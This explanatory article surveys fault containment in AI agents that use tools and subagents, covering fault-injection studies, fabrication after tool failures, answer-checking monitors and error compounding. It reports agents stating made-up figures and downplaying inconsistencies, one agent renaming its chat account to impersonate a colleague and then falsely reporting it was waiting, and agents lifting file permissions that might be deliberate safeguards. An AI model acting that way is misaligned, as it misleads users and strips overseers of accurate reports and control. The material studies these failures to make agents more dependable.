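# Fault containment in AI agents that use tools and subagents

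## What can fail inside an AI agent, and what does it mean to contain a fault?

Fault containment means keeping the effects of a fault inside a chosen boundary, so that one broken part does not make the rest of the system fail. Engineers have long designed ships, power grids and telephone exchanges this way. The same problem arises in AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. An agent may query databases, call payment services and hand parts of the task to other agents, and any of these can fail outright or return something wrong. The software around the model must then stop the run, continue with reduced capabilities, or continue as before, and the people responsible for the run may not find out about the fault.

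### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), sums up the design of an agent as a large language model (LLM) plus a harness. The model only turns text into more text. The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is ordinary program code that builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests, keeps track of state and enforces limits.

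Suppose an online shop gives an agent 400 disputed orders. The agent has to look them up in the shop's database, check each order with the payment provider, issue a refund where the shop's policy allows one, and have a second agent write a summary for the finance department.

The steps are much the same as those *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, the text the model sees at a given step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this query on the orders table". A tool call is only text until the harness executes it, so nothing has happened to the database yet. The harness then runs the query, appends the output to the context, and sends the whole context back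 to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times and ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

The model gets information about the database and the payment provider only through text that the harness supplies, and the model's own output ordinarily ends the run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, lists the labels that the harness attaches to finished runs. A run gets an error label if it reaches a turn or spending limit or stops on an execution error, and the label "success" if the model simply stops calling tools. The label records how the loop ended, and no step in the basic loop checks the model's closing message against the shop's records. Turn and spending limits apply only if the developer sets them.

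The context has a maximum size, and long runs reach it. Both companies' harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the refund policy was in the opening message, the agent could lose one of the policy's conditions around order 250 even though every tool still worked.

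A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts and gives part of a task. The parent's model requests it through a tool call, and the harness starts a second loop with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent passes it one text prompt and gets back only its final message. This keeps the parent's context short, but the parent receives a report without the evidence behind it. A subagent writing the refund summary also depends on the figures in its prompt unless it looks them up again.

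### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

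The distinctions matter because a fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. A fault can lie dormant. For example, a refund tool that mishandles currencies without decimals does no harm until it handles an order in yen. An error causes no failure if the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until a message or signal indicates its presence.

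When parts of a system depend on one another, faults, errors and failures form a chain. Suppose the database tool returns the wrong amount for an order. This is a failure of the tool and an external fault for the agent. The wrong amount, now in the agent's context, is an error. The agent then fails by refunding the wrong sum, which in turn is a fault for the shop's accounts. Containing the fault means breaking this chain at a chosen point.

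### Kinds of fault

The terms loud and quiet come from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which injected faults into the tools of working agents. A loud fault produces an explicit error, such as a timeout, a missing tool, or a request rejected because a parameter was renamed. A quiet fault produces a result that looks valid but is wrong or incomplete, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element. Avižienis and colleagues had already made nearly the same distinction, between signaled and unsignaled failures, and they add that the detection mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. The distinction matters for agents because they overlook quiet faults far more often than loud ones.

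Even a fault that raises an explicit error reaches the model only as text. According to Anthropic, when the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A conventional program halts on an error its programmer did not handle, whereas an agent loop continues with another model output, which may or may not be sensible.

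Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault passes by itself, as when the payment provider is overloaded for two seconds. A persistent fault remains until someone repairs it, as when the shop's access key has expired. How long a fault lasts is separate from how loud it is, and ToolMaze, a benchmark that Kraishan reviews, tests all combinations of the two. The agent often cannot tell from a single error message whether a fault is transient or persistent. The classical test is to try again and see if the error recurs, which would mean the fault is not transient. Retrying a database query has almost no downside, but retrying a refund may pay the customer twice.

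The last distinction is where the fault occurs, which can be in a tool, the model's reasoning, a subagent or the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from public collections and recorded, for each run, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Broken tools made up a small share of these faults.

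| Origin of the fault | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication: a fact, result or check that the agent never obtained | 25 |
| Observation misread or dropped | 10 |
| Coordination between agents | 8 |
| Interface to a tool | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| External environment | 1 |

The top three rows, all faults in how the model interpreted its information, account for 79 percent. This figure needs some discounting because a language model did the annotation, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators. The tasks were also question answering and programming in sandboxes, where outside services had little chance to fail, so an agent that issues refunds through a live payment provider would probably encounter more tool faults.

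A subagent can fail in any of these ways, and handing it a task can introduce further faults. In ten of the runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

Harness faults are easy to miss because people tend to look for the agent that made the mistake. Wang and colleagues discovered one by accident in 26 of 58 runs of one system. A content filter at the model provider rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the loop crashed. In 25 of those runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these 25 runs, usually the one that browsed the web. The finding comes from a plain text search of the raw logs, so it does not depend on the annotating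 model.

### What sets agents apart from ordinary programs

Conventional software also has timeouts, stale data and crashed workers, and engineers have developed remedies for them over half a century. Wang and colleagues name three ways agents violate the assumptions behind those remedies.

When an agent repeats a request, its model writes the request again, and the new version may differ in content or form, whereas an ordinary program sends the same request. Payment systems prevent double payment with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request. If the harness derives the key from the request's text, the key no longer matches when the model writes "arrived damaged" instead of its earlier "damaged item". Whole runs also vary. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time.

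An intact piece of state can also be false. A checksum proves that nobody has altered a stored record, and alteration is the main concern in most software. But the line "order 217: customer eligible" can remain in an agent's context exactly as the model wrote it and still be untrue, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

An agent's actions also affect systems it does not control. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has made, and many frameworks keep no record of which external actions the agent has already taken.

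The last two problems occurred together in a run from a simulated software company, retold by Wang and colleagues. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat log was intact, but the agent's belief that Alex Turner had received the question was false. The account still had its new name when the run ended, and rewinding the agent would not have changed it back.

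### Containing a fault

Containing a fault means stopping its effects at a boundary. This is less than repairing it, since the fault may still be there and the part that has it may be useless. In the refund run, the boundary could enclose one tool call, one order, the subagent or the whole batch. Avižienis and colleagues write of error confinement areas, and note that these are easiest to define clearly where a component checks its own output as it works. Developers of ordinary software set boundaries with techniques such as supervision trees, in which supervisor processes restart, stop or report the workers below them, and bulkheads, which partition resources or permissions.

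Designers must also choose how the system responds once it detects a fault, and the terms for these responses are not settled. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving widely use the main terms but mostly don't define them, and that the existing definitions are partly ambiguous.

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state, often a stop, when it detects a fault. For example, a valve in a gas cooker shuts off the gas after the flame goes out. Avižienis and colleagues instead call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Under this definition, stopping is safe only if it does little harm, which is clear for a cooker but less clear for a refund run that halts at order 180.

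A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault. For example, when the mains power fails, a laptop switches to its battery and the user can keep working.

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced function that is still correct within stated limits. For example, after certain engine faults, the control unit in many cars restricts power and lights a warning lamp, so the driver can still reach a garage slowly.

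The lamp and the laptop's battery symbol are both part of the design. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that only masks its faults will hide a gradual and possibly fatal loss of its reserves. Without the symbol, the laptop's user wouldn't learn of the power cut until the battery ran out and the screen went dark.

### Four faults in the refund run

The opening query may return only 200 of the 400 rows it should. The fault is quiet because every row is correct and nothing marks the list as partial. If the cause is a fixed cap on rows per query, the fault is also persistent, since repeating the query will return the same 200 rows. If the database manual states the cap, the tool worked as specified, and the fault lies with a harness that passed on the first page without noting that there were more, or with a model that never requested the next page. The agent may then process those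 200 rows correctly and report that it has settled all the disputes, although the other 200 customers have heard nothing.

A refund call may time out. This fault produces an error and is probably transient, but neither the error message nor the rest of the agent's context shows whether the refund went through. Wang and colleagues point out that a response can be lost after a transaction succeeds, so the provider may have paid the customer before the connection dropped.

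The subagent may loop, fetching the same records and redrafting the same paragraph. Until some limit cuts it off, it returns neither an error nor a wrong answer, so the failure fits neither the loud nor the quiet type. If the developer has set a turn limit for the subagent, Anthropic's harness gives the parent the unfinished text, marked as partial, but the refunds have already gone out by then.

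Finally, the agent may misread the refund policy. Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the agent counts from the day of purchase. The database returns the right rows and the payment provider accepts every call, but the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers whose parcels came late. The misreading stays in the context, so the agent applies it to every later order, and nothing outside the model compares its decisions with the policy.

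## Do agents notice when a tool has failed?

Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, a method long used by engineers of dependable systems. Researchers deliberately break a tool at a chosen moment and record what the agent does next. Because they know what went wrong and when, they can distinguish an agent that missed the fault from one that noticed it but found no way around it. In *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), models given a broken calculator often accepted its wrong results. Two larger experiments from autumn 2026 follow agents through whole multi-step tasks, one recording whether the agent notices the fault and the other whether its final answer is true.

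### What agents notice

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. A layer of code between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per run. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, and the quiet one was a wrong value in an otherwise normal response. Six models ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of them with no fault planned. Kraishan dropped 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool.

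To measure noticing, a judge model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, then labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether the trial contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9 percent of the 92 trials they both coded. The test for recovery is stricter. A run counts as recovered only if it leaves the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

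| Condition | Agent treats the result as a problem | End state matches a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3 percent of the loud faults and 58.8 percent of the quiet ones. The loud faults call for different responses (retry, find another tool, rewrite the call), yet their detection rates are within half a point of each other, so agents apparently react to the error message itself. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as the size of the car's fuel tank or the length of the same list a moment earlier. Agents sometimes made that comparison, but in other runs they saw the inconsistency and played it down in their report to the user.

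The 26.8 percent in the top row is a rate of false reports, because it covers fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. Agents would therefore have reported a problem with some of the altered values even without the alteration, which adds only 32 points to the rate.

Measuring recovery requires the same kind of baseline, because even fault-free runs often end in different states. The rate at which they end in the same state ranges from 84.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7 percent for three of the other models. If Kraishan had assumed that fault-free runs always agree, a timeout would have seemed to prevent recovery in 40 percent of runs. When recovery is compared with the measured baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowers it.

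The 60.4 percent for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks because the measure compares only the state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user leaves that state unchanged, so the measure misses the error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports the same problem with faults modelled on real production incidents. About two thirds of the runs in which a corrupted value had spread still passed the benchmark's own test.

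Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7 percent of trials where they missed it. These raw figures combine different types of fault, though, and a wrong value is both the hardest fault to notice and, by this measure, one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often. When Kraishan also accounts for which model ran the trial, this difference shrinks enough that chance could explain it.

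After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the type of fault. They nearly always changed the arguments, and strictly identical repeats occurred in fewer than 2 percent of trials. A harness that detects loops by looking for identical calls would miss most of these repeated calls.

Some loud faults may also be harder to handle than others. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. Agents completed 98.75 percent of runs when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75 percent when the only faults were rate limits, the errors a service returns when it receives too many requests. They tended to give up on a rate limit when they should have waited and tried again. The gap is only four runs out of 80,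 so it is weak evidence that rate limits are harder to handle.

### From a missed fault to a false answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded agents' final answers to users. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives agents eight tools that work on real files with operating-system permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. Each of the 30 tasks has a known right answer and an alternative way to reach it if the first fails. Of the nine types of fault, three (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) clear up on half of all retries, and the other six persist. Four models (Llama 3.1 in its 8B and 70B sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) produced 2,100 runs with a fault.

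A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the truth. It graded each one as correct, fabricated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact), or an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result).

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
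| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or page not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Correct recovery ranged from 18.9 percent for the small Llama model to 67.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4. Fabrication ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for the small Llama. Models with similar recovery rates can fabricate at very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 percent) but fabricated in 19.0 percent of runs. When it failed to find the right answer, it asserted a wrong one about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek-V4.

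In one run, a read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The true total was $48,750, but the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", and nothing in that sentence showed that rows were missing.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but the difference is small. The fault type accounts for 6.1 percent of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8 percent, while most of the variation between runs comes from other factors.

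### Silent ingestion

Partial data leads to fabrication more often than a refusal does. Kaynar and colleagues argue that the cause is what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. A different possible explanation is pressure, in which the agent retries, fails, fills its context with confusing output and eventually makes something up.

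Their retry counts give some support to silent ingestion. Runs in which the agent repeated a visibly failing call three or more times ended in fabrication 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for runs with at most one retry. But a truncated result never visibly fails, so every run with such a result falls into the low-retry group and pushes up its fabrication rate. Among permission and login errors alone, fabrication stays between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retries. The counts are evidence against the pressure explanation, but they can't establish silent ingestion by themselves, because an agent that doesn't repeat a call may have distrusted the result and gone to another source.

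Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the tool, the point in the run and the persistence of the fault the same, and varied only the content of the faulty response. The tool returned a misleading partial result, a valid but empty one, or an explicit denial. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with the partial result, 19.8 percent with the empty one and 16.0 percent with the denial. They also reached the correct answer more often after a denial (60.5 percent) than after a partial result (42.0 percent), presumably because the denial prompted them to look for another source. The effect varies a good deal by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs with a partial result and never after a denial, while the small Llama model fabricated in 37 percent and 33 percent.

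Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, ran a cleaner but narrower test. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned something unusable, so that the only truthful answer was to report the failure. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the data could not support or blamed an invented policy for the missing value. When the response carried an error status, no answer was dishonest. When it carried the status "ok", the rate depended on what stood in the value's place and reached 45.3 percent for values that the tool had blacked out. (The definition is broad: an agent that passes on a garbled string as the account balance counts as fabricating.)

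Truncated data was among the safest faults in this test, at 3.5 percent, while missing rows were the most dangerous in RetryRealistic, probably because missing rows are harder to notice. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which left a visible gap. A sales table with half its rows missing has no visible gap, and the remaining rows still add up to a total.

### A monitor that checks the answer

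Kaynar and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the run. Once an error has appeared, this monitor reviews every further step and may send the agent an instruction, for example to stop repeating a call that can never succeed. An early version simply asked the monitor whether the final answer was fabricated. That worked badly. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 struck correct answers and 46 struck wrong ones, because the monitor did not know the right answer either. The final version replaces this question with four narrower checks, and ordinary code carries out all but the last:

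- Grounding: the code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
- Surface: if the answer contains no checkable value, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
- Recompute: for sums, averages and counts, the code calculates the figure again from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This runs before the grounding check can reject anything, since a correctly computed total may not appear in any tool output.
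- Drift: the monitor model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which may revise it once, so a mistaken veto does limited harm.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Fabrication fell for every model. The Llama models gained most in correct answers (from 19 to 39 percent and from 33 to 55 percent), though some of that gain may reflect advice from a much stronger model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct recovery also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor adds considerable overhead, averaging 6.4 calls per run alongside the agent's 11 steps.

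The monitor did little against partial results. It reduced fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and not at all without the drift check. Its step-by-step review starts only after an error message, which a truncated result doesn't produce, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The final checks don't help much either, because they compare the answer with what the tools returned. In the refund run, where the first query returns 200 of 400 disputed orders, a total computed from those 200 would pass both the grounding check and the recomputation. Catching the fault requires information from outside the query result, such as a separate count of the orders in the database.

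Permission errors had the lowest rate of correct recovery, 6.6 percent, partly because the testbed stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted this block, DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7 to 81.9 percent correct on the affected tasks by repairing the permissions itself, while the small Llama model only went from 0 to 4.2 percent. Unlocking the file was correct in the testbed, where the lock was a fault, but in a company's file system the lock may be deliberate and produce the same "permission denied" message. An agent could then remove a safeguard without mentioning it in its report.

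### Do stronger models notice more?

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that covers stronger models than either of the main experiments, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault: loud and transient, loud and persistent, quiet and transient, and quiet and persistent. The quiet faults are often obvious, with physically impossible values, missing fields, or results that contradict themselves.

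Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks when there was no fault, 49 percent with a transient loud fault and 5.75 percent with a transient quiet one, even though a single retry would have fixed the quiet fault. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the nine models still recovered on average from only 81 percent of transient loud faults and about 28 percent of transient quiet ones. They recovered from 38 percent of persistent loud faults and about 18 percent of persistent quiet ones. Averaged over transient and persistent faults, the recovery rate was 37 points lower for quiet faults than for loud ones.

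Larger models did better, but mostly on tasks without faults. Across the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a completion rate 17.9 points higher on those tasks, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. This trend is uncertain because the six models come from several developers and differ in much besides size. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 completed only 10.9 percent overall of the harder ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults.

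*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a test in which agents asked a catalogue how many records matched two or three conditions. The catalogue mishandled the query, for instance by ignoring a condition, and returned a plausible but wrong number. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which appear to be the newest models with published results of this kind, gave a wrong answer in 70.2 percent of these runs. The rate was only slightly higher, at 74.0 percent, for seven models with published weights.

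This test is harsh because the catalogue returns only the number, and repeating the query returns the same number. An agent can discover the fault only by running other queries and comparing the results. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how carefully GPT-5.6 reads tool output. It shows that a better model can't detect a fault from a response that contains no sign of it, which is one argument for having the harness run the extra queries.

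The percentages from Kraishan and from Kaynar and colleagues describe small or older models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the best current agents miss a blatant fault. It is less clear that they overstate the problem with truncated data, because even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable agent in RetryRealistic, fabricated in 27.2 percent of runs with such data.

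### Does reasoning help?

The two main experiments seem to give conflicting results about reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no gain in recovery. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning (chain of thought) from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. It rose for every model and every type of fault, including from 38 to 52 percent for partial results.

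The comparisons differ, however. Kaynar and colleagues ran each model with and without its reasoning. In Kraishan's experiment, even the plain models had instructions to work step by step and could comment on results as they went, so it compares some reasoning with more reasoning. The models within the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs also differ in training, which may have changed more than the amount of reasoning.

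The studies also measure different outcomes. Kraishan's judge looked for signs of a problem in what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Reasoning models may do this more often, working out in their private reasoning that a value looks wrong and then trying something else without saying why. That would explain why they changed course more while seeming to notice less. Kraishan instead suggests that deliberation helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check a value. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Kaynar and colleagues avoid this problem because they grade only the final answer.

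The studies agree that reasoning did not help agents recover from a fault. Removing chain of thought left the share of correct answers almost unchanged (45.6 and 45.5 percent), but fabrications replaced some honest failures, which fell from 37 to about 29 percent. Reasoning therefore made these agents more likely to admit that they had failed. Panthi and Abdelfattah also found no effect on success when they switched reasoning on within the same model. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 14 to 13 completed tasks out of 80, and V4 Pro went from 13 to 14.

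The finding on fabrication is firmer than the one on noticing. The difference in noticing that Kraishan reports comes largely from the Qwen pair, where it is 16.6 points. For Claude, the difference depends on which statistical model is used. For DeepSeek, it could be chance, and the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text that the harness never executed. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a model without reasoning, but it also doesn't support the idea that more reasoning makes an agent more likely to notice failures.

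Reflecting on a failure did not help agents recover in Gupta's tests. Agents that wrote a critique of their failed attempt recovered from 35 of 52 faults, while simpler agents without this step recovered from 38 of 47.

### Prompts and training

The simplest remedy, telling the agent to be careful, did not improve detection in Kraishan's test. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of both Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they had expected. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. A short disclaimer had worked for Sun and colleagues, but their models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's had to spot the anomaly in the middle of a task.

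A longer warning helped considerably in ToolMaze. Under transient quiet faults, it raised the share of tasks completed from 6.75 to 43.25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75 to 27.75 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the prompt, Zhu and colleagues warn the agent that tools may fail and list what to check, namely whether the expected fields are present, the values make sense, and the types fit the next step. They also tell it to stop and report if a step proves impossible. Any part of this prompt could explain why the result differs from Kraishan's, and so could the stronger models or the more obvious faults. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

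Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, and the agents gave almost as many correct answers as before. Fabrication fell most where the agent had seen an error, as with denied permissions (from 15 to 6 percent). It did not fall for partial results (38 percent without the instruction, 40 percent with it), because an agent that assumes its data is complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

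Sethi and colleagues got the largest effect from a one-sentence instruction to state whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering. It cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. All their faulty responses were visibly unusable, so the instruction may help much less when a faulty result looks complete. They also read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

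Training can help more than prompting, at least for faults that produce visible errors. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) injected failures into existing records of tool use, used GPT-5 to write the recovery steps, and trained smaller models on more than 50,000 of these examples. For Gemma 3 12B, the recovery rate rose from 23.75 percent to 89.86 percent (89.68 in the detailed results), and false claims of success fell from 71 to about 17 per 100 failures.

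The training accounts for only part of this. When a tool fails, the PALADIN agent also looks up the most similar case in a collection of about 55 known failures and follows the recovery step stored there. Without the lookup, Gemma's recovery rate was 61.4 percent. The lookup matches cases by their error signatures, so it would have little to match if a tool returned a wrong value in a normal-looking response. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the runs, so it is unclear how well the agents would handle failures in real services.

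### When the fault is in the model

In all these experiments, the tools broke and the model stayed intact. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) damaged the model instead. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight out of the model's billions, which imitates a memory error too large for the usual error correction in graphics processors to repair.

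One common result was a malformed tool call, which the tool cannot execute. Such calls appeared in 2.3 percent of faulty runs with Granite 4.1, 11.0 percent with Qwen3.6 and 61.4 percent with Qwen3.8. The agents still completed the task in 3.3, 24.4 and 25.9 percent of the runs with malformed calls, respectively. They recovered either by noticing that the intended change had not happened, or by comparing their call with the tool's description and rewriting it. The low recovery rates are not surprising, because the weight stays damaged and the same model has to write the correction.

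No agent recovered from what the researchers call a token storm, in which the model repeats one fragment of text until it reaches its output limit. The harness contributed to this because it ended the run as soon as a turn contained no valid action.

Other bit flips left the model fluent and its tool calls valid but changed what the calls did, for example by putting a wrong number into a request. With one such fault, Qwen3.6 completed 58 percent of the benchmark's full set of tasks, compared with 56 percent for the intact model. But it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data it read more often, in 43 percent of attacks compared with 31 percent for the intact model.

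## How far does one error travel through a run?

An agent that misses a fault usually keeps working, and its later steps build on whatever the fault left behind. The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p* and that nothing repairs an error. A run of *n* steps then stays free of errors with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a run of 100 steps has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error.

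If the agent or the harness catches and repairs 90 percent of errors as they occur, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and the chance of a good result after 100 steps rises to about 90 percent. More generally, if the system catches and repairs a share *c* of errors, the chance of a good result after *n* steps is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

Engineers call this share "coverage". The term dates from the late 1960s, when engineers at IBM modelled computers that replace a broken part with a spare and found that reliability depended heavily on how often the replacement worked. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the probability that a fault-tolerance technique is effective, given that a fault or error has occurred. The table applies the formula to steps that succeed 99 percent of the time.

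| Coverage | Good result after 100 steps | Good result after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An error is covered only if it is both detected and correctly repaired. A check that detects 95 percent of errors and leads to a correct repair in 95 percent of those cases therefore has about 90 percent coverage. With 90 percent coverage, a run of 1,000 steps does no better than a run of 100 steps with no coverage.

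Strigini points out in *Fault tolerance and resilience* (2012) that coverage depends on the type of fault, so a figure measured on one mix of faults may not hold for another. If we assume, optimistically, that agents repaired every fault they noticed in Kraishan's tests, the 100-step run would succeed 92 percent of the time with loud faults and 66 percent with quiet ones.

Trying to recover from an error can make a system less reliable. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, showed that this can happen when a system tries to recover from a seemingly transient error instead of discarding the component, unless error detection is nearly perfect. If the component is still faulty, the second attempt may produce an undetected error. An agent takes the same risk when it retries a failed query until it gets a plausible number.

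### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is wrong for agents. After the refund agent misreads the 30-day rule, for example, it makes the wrong decision on every later order with a late parcel, so errors come in clusters. If errors still averaged one per 100 steps but came in groups of five, about 82 percent of 100-step runs would contain no error, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. The remaining runs would typically contain five or more.

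Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's own errors affect its later steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the only difficulty was carrying out the steps correctly over many turns.

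Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

To find out why accuracy falls over a run, Sinha and colleagues set the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even with a fully correct record, so the length of the context had some effect. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a correct record but got worse with a faulty one. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text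 in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

The measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This separates two effects that both produce wrong totals. One wrong total makes all later totals wrong even if the model adds correctly from then on, and self-conditioning makes the later additions less accurate.

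Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, but prompting the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it. Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than these figures suggest. However, reasoning does not correct a wrong total carried over from an earlier step unless the model recalculates it.

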